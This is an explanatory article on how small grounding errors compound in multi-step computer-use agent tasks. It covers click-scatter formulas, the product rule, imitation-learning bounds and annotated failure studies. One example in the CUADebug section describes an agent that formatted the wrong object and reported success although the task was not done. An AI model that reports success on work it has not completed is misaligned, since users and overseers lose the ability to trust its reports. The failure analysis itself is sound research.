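# How small grounding errors compound in multi-step GUI tasks, and what interaction history does to reduce them

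## How a screen-reading agent chooses where to click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus, buttons and icons on a screen. It receives screenshots and outputs mouse clicks and keystrokes. Developers use these agents for programs that can't be automated another way, and for tasks that involve several programs, such as moving figures from an email into a spreadsheet. The agent's main component is a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts images and text and produces text.

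Screen-reading agents now mostly succeed on short tasks. The model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team and the research group XLANG Lab, scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday desktop jobs that took it 14 steps on average. On the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the same model averaged 219 steps and completed 18.5% in full. Those tasks take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, according to the research group Epoch AI. They are also harder in other ways, so length alone may not explain the gap. But a mistake in a longer task can affect more later steps, and a click that lands a few pixels off its target is about the smallest mistake an agent can make. Whether such a click spoils later steps, and whether a record of earlier actions helps the model avoid it, depends on how the agent picks a point on the screen.

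### One turn of the loop

A program captures a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model writes a short decision, then an action with coordinates. The program carries out the action, waits briefly for the interface to settle, and captures the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers using Claude models, gives the example of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model's reply contains a sentence about opening the web browser, a left click at (512, 742), and a request for a new screenshot. The coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

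Because the program does the clicking, a click can miss even though the model picked the right point. Developers often shrink screenshots before sending them, and their code must then scale the model's coordinates back up to the size of the real display. If it doesn't, every click is off in the same direction. Shrinking also makes small targets smaller. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel-wide checkbox on a very high-resolution display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280-by-720 image.

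Some agents take one action per screenshot. Others can send a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. The typed text goes into whatever the click selected, so if the click misses, the text goes to the wrong place before the model can see the error. Anthropic recommends batching actions only when they do not depend on each other's visible results.

### Planning and grounding

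In each turn of the loop, the agent has to plan and ground. Planning means deciding what to do next, in words, and grounding means turning a description of a screen element into the position where the agent should act. Some systems use a separate model for each. The planner might ask for a click on the "Settings app icon", an example from the planner prompt in *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), without saying where the icon is. The grounding model then takes the screenshot and the phrase and returns a pair of coordinates. *Aria-UI* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a grounding model built for this arrangement. Its coordinates run from 0 to 1000 in each direction, so (812, 455) on a 1280-by-720 screenshot means the pixel at about (1039, 328).

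Other systems train one model to do both the planning and the grounding. *UI-TARS* (2025) calls this design a "native agent model", and Qwen-CUA is a recent example. *UI-TARS* argues that a chain of separate modules depends on hand-written prompts, which developers must rewrite when the software changes, and that a fault in any module can make the whole chain fail. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) likewise treats separately trained modules as a transitional stage on the way to fully end-to-end training. Anthropic still suggests using two models for advanced workflows, with a stronger reasoning model planning and a cheaper one clicking. Having two models also lets researchers replace the grounding model while keeping the same planner and see how the results change.

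The split also makes mistakes easier to classify. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024), which introduced the grounding model UGround, separates planning errors, where the planner describes the wrong element, from grounding errors, where the description is right but the coordinates are wrong. Clicking the icon beside "Save" when the planner described "Save" is a grounding error, while clicking "Save" because the planner described it when the task called for "Export" is a planning error. When a single model does both jobs, the errors are harder to tell apart because the main evidence of which element it meant to click is the text it writes before the coordinates.

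Grounding is hard because layouts differ between programs, screens differ in shape, and content moves. Many icons also have meanings that nobody could work out from the drawing. One example in the UGround paper is a stylised dollar sign that stands for the payment app Zelle.

### What the model has to go on

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, use a compact notation for all this. The task instruction is $u$, the screenshot at step $i$ is $o_i$, and the action at step $i$ is $a_i$. The interaction history before step $i$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far:

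$$h_{i-1} = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_{i-1}, a_{i-1})$$

The model acts as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action given what the model receives. The agent draws its next action from that distribution:

$$a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, o_i, h_{i-1})$$

The machine's full state $s_i$ includes its files, settings, clipboard and open programs. The agent's action changes this state to $s_{i+1}$, but the agent receives only the next screenshot, $o_{i+1}$.

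A screenshot shows only part of that state. For example, a text editor can look the same before and after someone copies a paragraph to the clipboard. If the task is to copy that paragraph into another document, a model that receives only $u$ and $o_i$ has the same input in both cases. It therefore produces the same probabilities and can't tell whether to copy or move on. Adding $h_{i-1}$ makes the inputs different. A screenshot can also leave out parts of the interface. Anthropic notes that the operating system, not the browser, draws certain drop-down menus, so a picture of the browser page omits the menu the model is supposed to use.

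Few agents receive the whole of $h_{i-1}$. The formula in *UItron* (2025) gives the agent a textual action history, which contains all past actions, and only the current screenshot. An interleaved history alternates earlier screenshots with the text of the actions taken on them, so designers must also choose a history window, the number of past steps or screenshots to keep. The agents in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) receive up to three past screenshots with their actions. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) mixes the two forms. It keeps screenshots for the latest five steps, including the current one, reduces the five steps before those to one-line descriptions, and drops anything older. Some current agents keep far more screenshots, and Qwen-CUA keeps up to 20.

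### A slide transition, at step 4

In an invented example, an agent has to add the Fade transition to slide 2 in a presentation program. At step 1, it clicks the thumbnail of slide 2 in the left-hand column. At step 2, it opens the Slide menu. At step 3, it clicks "Slide Transition", which opens a panel of effects on the right. At step 4, the planner writes "Click Fade", and the grounding model has to find that option on the screen.

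The table shows the grounding model's input at that moment, loosely following the prompt templates that Yang and colleagues used. Developers measure a model's input in tokens, which are fragments of words or images. The counts here use Anthropic's figure of roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per screenshot and an estimate of about 20 for each line of text. Models from other companies encode images differently, so only the proportions apply to them.

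| Form of history | Input at step 4 | Rough cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current screenshot; "Click Fade" | 1,000–1,800 |
| Textual | The task; "Step 1: click slide 2. Step 2: open the Slide menu. Step 3: click Slide Transition"; current screenshot; "Click Fade" | 1,100–1,900 |
| Interleaved, one earlier screenshot | The task; steps 1 and 2 as text; the screen before step 3, then step 3 as text; current screenshot; "Click Fade" | 2,100–3,700 |
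| Interleaved, all earlier screenshots | The task; the screens before steps 1, 2 and 3, each followed by its action; current screenshot; "Click Fade" | 4,100–7,300 |

A single model that does both jobs would receive the same material without the planner's "Click Fade", and always with the task.

Text costs almost nothing to send compared with screenshots. The difference grows with the length of the task, because an agent that keeps every screenshot sends the old ones again at each step. Over 14 steps, it sends 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 images, against 14 for an agent that sends only the current one. Caching reduces the cost, since Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for input that has not changed since the previous request. But cached screenshots still count toward the limit on how much a model can take in at once, and Anthropic says that well under 100 screenshots fill a 200,000-token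 window.

A text history can hide a missed click because it records what the agent set out to do. Suppose the click on slide 2 at step 1 missed, and slide 1 is still selected. The history at step 4 is the same as if the click had worked. The current screenshot shows a highlight around slide 1, but the model has to look for it while the history indicates that slide 2 is selected. The agent then clicks Fade accurately but applies the transition to the wrong slide. *PAL-UI* (2025) argues that plain lists of actions give little sense of progress without the surrounding screens, and that agents that do not check whether an action worked tend to repeat failed actions.

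### Why the past might help find an element

In the slide example, history barely matters for grounding because the panel has only one item called Fade and the instruction names it. Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of screen where history should help more. After an agent has typed into a box, its next target is often a button such as "Submit" or "Search", so the last action makes some elements more likely than others. In a nested menu, each click narrows the options for the next. Once the agent has opened "Format" and then "Text", the entry it wants is probably in the list that just opened, rather than in a toolbar that contains the same word.

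Elements that look exactly alike are a stronger case. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows identical "plus" icons that do different things depending on context, and operations that work only after certain earlier steps. If two identical icons are on the screen and neither their surroundings nor the instruction distinguishes them, a model without history can only guess. The agent's recent actions may show which one to click.

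For many clicks, the current screen may be enough. Shao and colleagues report that when a program explores apps by random or shallow search, over 70% of the resulting traces reduce to self-explanatory actions such as opening a menu or going back. Real tasks may have a different mix, and the study, which was about collecting training data, did not test whether history resolves the ambiguity when the screen is not enough.

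A good planner further reduces the benefit of giving history to the grounding model. If the planner has read the history and writes "click the plus icon next to Contacts", the instruction already contains the useful part of that history. History should therefore help a grounding model most when instructions are terse, and some of its value to the whole agent may come from better plans rather than more accurate clicks. History can also mislead the grounding model. "Submit" is a sensible guess after the agent types into a form, but it is wrong if three more boxes need filling.

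### Scores, and what each kind of test can detect

Element accuracy is the share of grounding attempts whose predicted point falls on the correct element. For $N$ attempts, with predicted point $p_j$ and correct element area $B_j$,

$$\text{element accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,p_j \in B_j\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A near miss and a wild one score the same. Step success is stricter: the whole action must be right, including its type (click, scroll, type), its target and any text. Task success rate is the share of whole tasks completed. An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right on every task can have a step success of 90% and a task success rate of zero.

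When a separate planner writes the instructions, element accuracy reflects planning errors as well as grounding errors. If the planner describes the wrong button and the grounding model finds that button, the step still counts as a miss. Only tests that supply a correct instruction for each step measure grounding alone.

An offline test uses recorded screens. The model names an action, the test compares it with the recorded one, and the next screen comes from the recording whatever the model did. The planner prompt in *GUIGuard-Bench* states that nothing the model returns will run on a real desktop. Offline tests need few resources, are repeatable, and let researchers compare forms of history on identical screens. But the model never sees the screen its own wrong click would have produced, and a history taken from the recording describes somebody else's mostly correct actions. Offline tests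 can also mark good answers wrong. *OSWorld* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for assuming that each task has a single solution and penalising the alternatives.

In a live test, the software is running and each action produces the next screen, so errors can compound, but agents can also notice and repair them. Scoring is usually based on the outcome. OSWorld's scripts, for example, inspect files and the state of applications (*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2026), so any route to the right result counts. Because a pass-or-fail score gives little information about which click went wrong, live results need annotation or controlled changes before they can support a claim about grounding.

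Six benchmarks supply much of the evidence on grounding and history. The first four are offline and the last two live.

- ScreenSpot pairs single screenshots from phones, desktops and websites with a human-written instruction for finding one element, and involves no history at all.
- AndroidControl consists of recorded phone tasks averaging 5.5 steps, in a "Low" version that supplies an instruction for every step and a "High" version that supplies only the overall task.
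- GUI-Odyssey has longer recorded phone tasks, about 15 steps on average, many of which move between apps.
- Multimodal-Mind2Web contains recorded tasks on websites, divided to test new tasks, new websites and new subject areas.
- AndroidWorld runs tasks on an emulated Android phone and checks the state of the device to decide whether the agent succeeded.
- OSWorld sets 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications; XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents the revised version that most recent agents report, while OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and harder benchmark.

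## The mathematics of error accumulation over many steps

Calculating task success rate from element accuracy requires an assumption about how a wrong click affects later steps. Different assumptions give very different success rates for the same agent.

### Target size

Suppose a grounding model aims at the centre of the right element, and its clicks scatter around that point in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 6 pixels in each direction. The 6 is only an illustration. A click hits a target of width $W$ and height $H$ if it lands within $W/2$ of the centre horizontally and within $H/2$ vertically. If the horizontal and vertical errors are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

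$$P(\text{hit}) = q(W/\sigma_x) \times q(H/\sigma_y), \qquad q(z) = \operatorname{erf}(z/\sqrt{8})$$

Here $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations, erf is the error function, and $q(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies between the edges of a target $z$ standard deviations wide. *Error-rate Prediction for Mouse-based Rectangular-target Pointing* (Yamanaka, 2023) derived the formula for people clicking rectangles with a mouse.

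A click aimed at a 16-pixel square icon has an 82% chance of landing within the icon's width and the same chance of landing within its height, so it hits about 67% of the time. For a 40-pixel button, the hit rate is about 99.8%. The checkbox that shrinks from 16 pixels to about 5 in a downsized screenshot would be hit roughly 10% of the time, if the scatter in the smaller image is still 6 pixels. The narrow side of a target matters most, so a text link 200 pixels wide and 16 high has a hit rate of 82%.

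Cutting the scatter from 6 pixels to 4 would raise the hit rate for the icon to 91%, while the rate for the button could rise almost no further. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) similarly reports that its method's gains over a matched model that outputs coordinates were largest on the smallest targets in four of five benchmarks. This is weak support for the formula, since most improvements are largest where there is most room to improve.

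Click errors may also not follow a bell curve. Yamanaka notes that people's clicks spread out more on wider targets, and Kasahara, Yamanaka and Miyashita (2026), in *Skewed Dual Normal Distribution Model*, found that finger taps near the edge of a phone screen follow a lopsided curve. Grounding models can also miss by choosing the wrong part of the screen. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, built a model that picks a 32-pixel patch of the screenshot and then a pixel inside it. One version missed 691 of the 1,581 targets in ScreenSpot Pro, which covers high-resolution professional software. In 185 of those misses, it chose a patch containing part of the target but the wrong pixel within it. In the other 506, the patch contained no part of the target, though some may have been only one patch away.

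If a grounding model clicks in the wrong place 5% of the time and its other clicks scatter as described above, its accuracy on the 40-pixel button falls to about 95%, and making the button bigger won't help.

### The product rule

A task of $n$ steps goes perfectly if step 1 is right, step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. If each of those probabilities equals $p$, the chance of a perfect run is

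$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With a 95% success rate per step, an agent gets through 20 steps about 36% of the time. At 99%, it gets through them about 82% of the time. Qwen-CUA's attempts on OSWorld 2.0 average 219 steps, and an agent would need a 99.7% success rate per step to finish half of its tasks at that length.

Agents can also repair mistakes. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, a step ends the run only when it goes wrong and stays wrong, so

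$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 95% | Half | 88% | 60% | 28% |
| 99% | None | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99% | Half | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The rule assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally hard, and that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. It also leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, which can themselves go wrong.

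For the same average accuracy per click, an agent is less likely to get every click right when some targets are harder to hit than others. Suppose an agent with the scatter described above clicks ten 40-pixel buttons and one 16-pixel icon. It gets all eleven right 66% of the time, compared with 70% if each click had the average accuracy of the eleven. Without the icon, it gets all ten buttons right 98% of the time.

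For the same average accuracy per step, an agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent is perfect on half of its 20-step tasks and 90% accurate per step on the rest. Its average accuracy is 95%, and it completes 56% of tasks, compared with 36% if it were 95% accurate per step on every task. The success rate therefore can't be calculated from average accuracy per step without also knowing how the errors are spread across tasks.

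*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) states the product rule for GUI grounding and builds it into its scoring. Its 216 tasks in medical imaging software mostly take two or three clicks, and scoring of a task stops at the first miss. One model, Qwen3-VL-Instruct, grounded the first step correctly in 63% of tasks and completed 35%. Shakeel and colleagues interpret such gaps as compounding error. But the screens are recorded, so a miss doesn't change what the model sees next, and the scoring rule itself makes any miss fail the whole task. The researchers acknowledge that stopping early may understate what a model can do.

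People also use the rule to explain failures that nobody has broken down by step. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared three ways of using a language model to query a code-analysis tool, and the one that made a chain of tool calls did worst. Narasimhan points out that if each of four calls has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 66%. But the 90% is hypothetical, and an agent that sees the result of each call has a chance to correct its mistakes.

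### Four things a wrong click can do

A click that misses "Save" may land on empty background and do nothing. It may open the wrong menu or window. It may move the keyboard focus, so that the next text the agent types goes into the wrong box. Or it may change saved data, for example by deleting a file or submitting a form. These outcomes differ in how visible they are and how easily the agent can undo them.

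The diagram below gives each outcome a share of the wrong clicks and a repair probability. All the numbers are invented.

```
On course --0.95--> next step
    |
   0.05  wrong click
    |
    +--0.40--> nothing happens        --0.80--> back on course
    +--0.30--> wrong window opens     --0.50--> back on course
    +--0.20--> keyboard focus moves   --0.10--> back on course
    +--0.10--> saved data changes     --0.10--> back on course

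    (every wrong click that is not repaired loses the task)
```

The overall repair rate is the average of the four, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$r = 0.4(0.8) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.2(0.1) + 0.1(0.1) = 0.5$$

That is the half-repaired case from the table, so the agent again completes 60% of 20-step tasks. The diagram also shows where the losses come from. Focus errors are a fifth of the wrong clicks in this example but cause 36% of the failures. If the agent learned to check where the cursor was before typing, and so repaired 60% of focus errors instead of 10%, its success rate would rise to 67% with the same click accuracy.

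Even a click that does nothing can trap an agent. The screenshot stays the same, so an agent without interaction history receives exactly the same input as before. If it always picks its most probable action, it will click the same wrong spot until it runs out of steps. Sampling its actions at random would give it a new chance at each step, and interaction history would at least show it that it had already tried that spot.

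A fixed repair probability is still a simplification because it ignores how long the agent carries on before anyone notices the error. For example, a moved focus is easy to fix before the agent types, but harder after it has filled in three boxes. Replay experiments address this by measuring success at different numbers of steps after the error.

### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar screens

The product rule uses the same accuracy for every step. But after a mistake, the agent may face a screen unlike any in its training data, where its accuracy may be much lower. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, were studying this problem long before computer-use agents existed.

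Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. On the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. Then

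$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Along the expert's path, the learner makes $T\varepsilon$ errors on average. Once it leaves that path, its training no longer guarantees how it will behave, so in the worst case it incurs the full cost on every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that some problems do produce quadratic growth, so no better bound holds in general.

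At a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 4 steps on a 20-step task and 16 on a 40-step task. At 5%, it allows 20 on a 20-step task, which is the maximum possible cost, so the bound gives no information in that case.

The result matters for GUI agents because offline tests measure something close to $\varepsilon$. A low error rate on such a test does not bound the error rate after the agent's own first mistake.

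The $T^2$ bound applies to losses that add up step by step, such as wasted actions, not to the chance of failing a task scored pass or fail. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, $R \times T \times \varepsilon$, where $R$ is the maximum total reward for a task. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$. If only the final result counts, $R$ is 1, and the learner's success rate falls below the expert's by at most about $T\varepsilon$. For 20 steps with a 1% error rate per step, that is 20 percentage points. The product rule gives 18, which is close to this worst case.

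Foster and colleagues also show that learners can avoid quadratic growth even for costs that add up. They analyse copying with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, and bound the error over a whole demonstration instead of one step at a time. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to $T$. This result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, and a set of possible policies that includes the expert's. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. But people who record GUI demonstrations don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and the researchers prove that quadratic growth can return when experts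 vary in this way.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner runs, and an expert gives the correct action for every state it visits, including states it reached by mistake. Those examples join the training data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. For a policy whose error rate on its own states is $\varepsilon'$, they prove that

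$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If any mistake costs at most three steps to undo, an error rate of 1% adds at most 0.6 over 20 steps and 1.2 over 40. Doubling the length doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. DAgger finds a policy that meets this kind of bound, up to a small constant, after enough rounds of training.

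Linear growth therefore requires training that covers the learner's own states and single mistakes that take few steps to undo. In a GUI, a dead click wastes one step and a wrong window perhaps two, but deleting the file that the task is about can make the task impossible. Because $u$ is a maximum, one irreversible button within the agent's reach is enough to push $u$ towards $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. In addition, $\varepsilon'$ can be larger than $\varepsilon$, because a policy may well make more errors on its own messy screens than on the expert's tidy ones.

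### Errors that shrink or grow

Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as with the movements of a robot arm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when states and actions are discrete. For continuous control, it cites *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) as showing that changes to the learning procedure alone cannot keep errors from growing exponentially.

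Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, use a recursion to describe both shrinking and growing errors:

$$e_{t+1} = J_t\,e_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $e_t$ is the distance between where the process is at step $t$ and where it should be, and $J_t$ is a matrix that describes how the next step stretches or shrinks that distance. If $J_t$ is the number 0.8 at every step, a 10-pixel error shrinks to about 1 pixel after ten steps. If it is 1.2, the error grows to about 62 pixels. With a full matrix, an error can shrink in one direction while growing in another.

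Some GUI tasks fit this model well. Suppose an agent draws a row of boxes and aligns each one with the box before it, adding a random error of 6 pixels each time. Each box's error carries over in full into the next, so $J_t$ is 1, and after 20 boxes the typical error is about 27 pixels. If the agent aligns each box with a fixed ruler instead, $J_t$ is 0, and the typical error stays at 6 pixels.

Button clicks are different because a click often works anywhere inside an element's boundary, as *GUI-G²* (2025) notes when explaining how it trains a grounding model. On a 16-pixel icon, a click 7 pixels to the right of centre leads to the same next screen as a perfect one, so the error does not carry forward. A click 9 pixels to the right misses, and the next screen may be completely different. The recursion cannot describe that jump because it requires small errors to have small effects. It also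 requires a distance between states, and there is no obvious distance between an open "Save" dialog and an open "Print" dialog. It does not model whether the agent can get back from one to the other, either. Cai and colleagues describe the equation as an analytical aid because the state of a reasoning process generally cannot be differentiated.

### Predictions that experiments could check

A researcher could test the target-size formula by running a grounding model many times on the same screenshot and instruction, as *SafeGround* (2026) does to estimate a model's uncertainty. The scatter of the clicks gives a predicted hit rate for every target size. If the formula is right, resizing the target on an otherwise identical screen should change accuracy as predicted, and most misses should land just outside the target's edge. If misses land on other elements instead, larger buttons will help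 less than the formula predicts.

The product rule predicts that the logarithm of the task success rate falls linearly with task length if the steps don't also get harder. A line that flattens out would suggest that errors cluster in certain tasks. The line doesn't show how many errors the agent repairs, because 95% per-step accuracy with half the errors repaired gives the same success rate as 97.5% with no repairs. Telling these cases apart requires a record of individual clicks. The rule also predicts that a grounding model that raises per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% should multiply the success rate on 20-step tasks by about 2.3 if nothing gets repaired.

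To compare the four outcomes, an experimenter could force one wrong click of each kind in running software and count how many tasks the agent still completes. If focus errors and dead clicks are equally harmful, a single repair probability is enough.

Unlike the product rule, the quadratic bound allows the error rate to rise after a mistake. Comparing an agent's accuracy just after its own errors with its accuracy on equally difficult screens from a correct run would show whether the rate rises. If it does, training on the agent's own mistakes should reduce the increase, and DAgger's bound suggests that the benefit will be greatest in software where mistakes are easy to undo.

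The recursion applies to drawing and dragging, where the offset at one step should predict the offset at the next, but not to successful clicks on ordinary buttons, where it should not.

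## What annotated failures show about a wrong click and its consequences

The diagram of four outcomes used invented shares and repair rates. One way to replace those numbers with evidence is to read failed runs and label what went wrong. Several research groups have done this since 2024 and found grounding problems in 7% to 53% of failures, depending on the study. Much of that spread probably comes from how they counted.

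### Early reports of repeated misclicks

*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined the 49 failures of an agent running GPT-4o on 65 OSWorld tasks. It used three error types, and a failed task could have more than one. Planning errors appeared in 17 of the failed tasks (35%), grounding errors in 26 (53%) and execution errors in 39 (80%). An execution error meant that the agent made a bad decision while carrying out the plan or failed to adjust, for example by repeating an action that hadn't worked.

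The researchers then traced 46% of the 39 execution errors to planning or grounding errors. They say that grounding errors in particular often lead to repeated actions, but they don't report how much of the 46% came from grounding.

Agent S also clicked differently from most current agents. Its model chose an element from a numbered list of those on the screen, and the software worked out where to click. A grounding error therefore usually meant choosing the wrong element, or clicking the centre of an element when the task needed a more precise spot. The formula for clicks scattering around a target doesn't describe such errors.

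*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in models that chose their own coordinates. It tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 50 generated desktop tasks at each of six difficulty levels. The models often identified the right element, such as the "Save" button, but clicked in the wrong place. Some of these clicks landed on advertisements or other icons, and some hid the target window or took the focus away from it. The models often repeated the same wrong click even though their input included their own earlier thoughts, so a written record of the failed attempt did not reliably prevent a repeat. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how often this pattern occurs.

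### A wrong icon in GIMP

Agashe and colleagues describe one failed run in enough detail to follow the error. The task was to make a picture's background transparent in GIMP, an image editor.

1. The agent adds an alpha channel, which stores transparency. This is a correct step.
2. It decides to pick the Fuzzy Select Tool, a magic-wand icon in GIMP's toolbox, so that it can select the background. This is also correct.
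3. It clicks "Activity" instead, a desktop button in the top-left corner of the screen. The desktop switches to its overview.
4. The agent switches back to GIMP.
5. It clicks "Activity" again, still taking it for the Fuzzy Select Tool.
6. It keeps repeating the mistake, and the task fails.

In this example, the click opened the wrong window, which is one of the four outcomes of a wrong click. The agent returned to GIMP, which would count as a recovery under the repair formula. But it then had the same screen and the same goal as before, and it chose the same wrong element again.

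Agent S had a component that read the run so far and gave advice, partly to prevent repetitive actions, but it did not stop this loop. Access to the interaction history is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't recognise from it that its last click hit the wrong thing.

### Missed targets on websites

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separate missed targets from other mistakes more cleanly in *Fara-1.5*. They trained three web-browsing models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and classified the errors of these models and GPT-5.4. One error type covers only cases where the agent identified the correct target but its coordinates missed it. Choosing the wrong product and referring to an element that isn't on the screen are separate types.

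An AI judge looked for every error in a run, so one run could have many labels. The table shows the percentage of analysed runs that contained at least one missed target.

| Benchmark | Fara1.5-4B | Fara1.5-9B | Fara1.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 24.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 45.4% | 46.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| WebTailBench | 35.6% | 38.1% | 31.2% | 31.0% |

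All three benchmarks use live websites, and WebVoyager is the easiest. On every benchmark, the largest Fara model missed targets in fewer runs than the smallest, but even GPT-5.4 missed them in nearly a third of the analysed runs on the two harder benchmarks.

The most common label for every model was "incomplete task execution", which appeared in 63% to 92% of runs. It covers skipped steps and stopping early, but doesn't identify the cause. If a missed click leaves an agent stuck until it runs out of steps, the run can get this label as well as one for the missed click.

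The percentages don't seem to be shares of failed runs, either. On Online-Mind2Web, the 4-billion-parameter model's rarest errors occur in 0.1% of analysed runs, which is only possible if the judge analysed at least 667 runs. The researchers ran each model three times on the benchmark's 300 tasks, so with a 57.3% success rate, this model failed about 384 times. Many of the analysed runs were therefore probably successes, in which any missed clicks didn't prevent the model from completing the task. The 45% in the table therefore can't be read as the share of failures caused by missed clicks.

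### Looking for a single root cause

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allowed only one label per run. Its annotators studied 204 failed OSWorld runs, 144 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 30 each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. They traced each run back from its final failure to the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced a new error instead of inheriting an old one.

*CUADebug* attributes 110 of 204 failures to reasoning and control, such as ignoring a requirement or misjudging progress. It attributes 36 to perception, 25 to grounding and interaction, 13 to external or system problems, and 20 to other causes. An earlier draft has the same counts for the four named categories but leaves out the 20 other cases, which raises the share for reasoning and control from 54% to 60%.

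Grounding and interaction errors therefore make up 12% of the 204 failures. Misplaced clicks probably make up less, because the category also includes using the wrong type of click, trying to use a disabled element and being distracted by a pop-up. But some misplaced clicks may be counted under reasoning and control, which has a subtype for actions that don't match the agent's stated plan.

The share of failures due to grounding and interaction also varied by agent. In the draft, it was 11 of 125 for Claude (9%), 6 of 29 for Gemini (21%) and 8 of 30 for Qwen (27%). The Gemini and Qwen samples are small, but a single figure for all computer-use agents would depend on which ones the researchers included.

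In one of the draft's examples, such an error went unnoticed through the rest of the task, which was to turn some barely visible slide numbers red. At step 2, the agent meant to select the text of the number, but its single click selected the surrounding frame. The agent then applied formatting and reported success, while the number stayed faint grey. This resembles the outcome in which the keyboard focus moves, because the later actions applied to the wrong object. The annotators classed it as a grounding error, but better aim might not have prevented it, because the text sits inside the frame and a single click there has a different effect from a double click.

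Two annotators labelled each run separately before discussing it. They agreed on the root-cause step in 86% of cases and on the broad category in 95%. The annotation tool described in the draft also showed them an AI debugger's diagnosis, which may have pushed both towards the same answer. If those diagnoses resembled the debugger's results in the later tests, the annotators didn't just copy them, because on the Claude runs the debugger matched the humans' category at most 61% of the time and their step at most 29%. Those figures are also a reason for caution about studies that rely on AI judges.

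Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found even fewer grounding errors. They examined 150 public runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI judges labelled all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every run on which the judges disagreed. The agent had done the task in 16 runs, the task was broken in 7, and the evidence was unclear in 5, which left 122 genuine failures.

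Each failed run got one diagnosis, for the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful. Only 9 (7%) were grounding errors. In the largest group, 36 runs (30%), the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The description doesn't suggest that those clicks missed the button, so an action loop alone isn't good evidence of a grounding error.

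### Why the shares can't be compared

| Study | Agents | Runs | Labelled by | Labels per run | Grounding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agashe and colleagues | Agent S with GPT-4o | 49 failures | Researchers | Several | 53% |
| Xie and colleagues | General-purpose models | No count | Researchers | No formal labels | None given |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Three Fara1.5 models, GPT-5.4 | No total given; probably includes successes | AI judge | Several | 17–47% |
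| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3.5 | 204 failures | People | One | 12% |
| Dong and colleagues | Various, from public runs | 122 genuine failures | AI judges and people | One | 7% |

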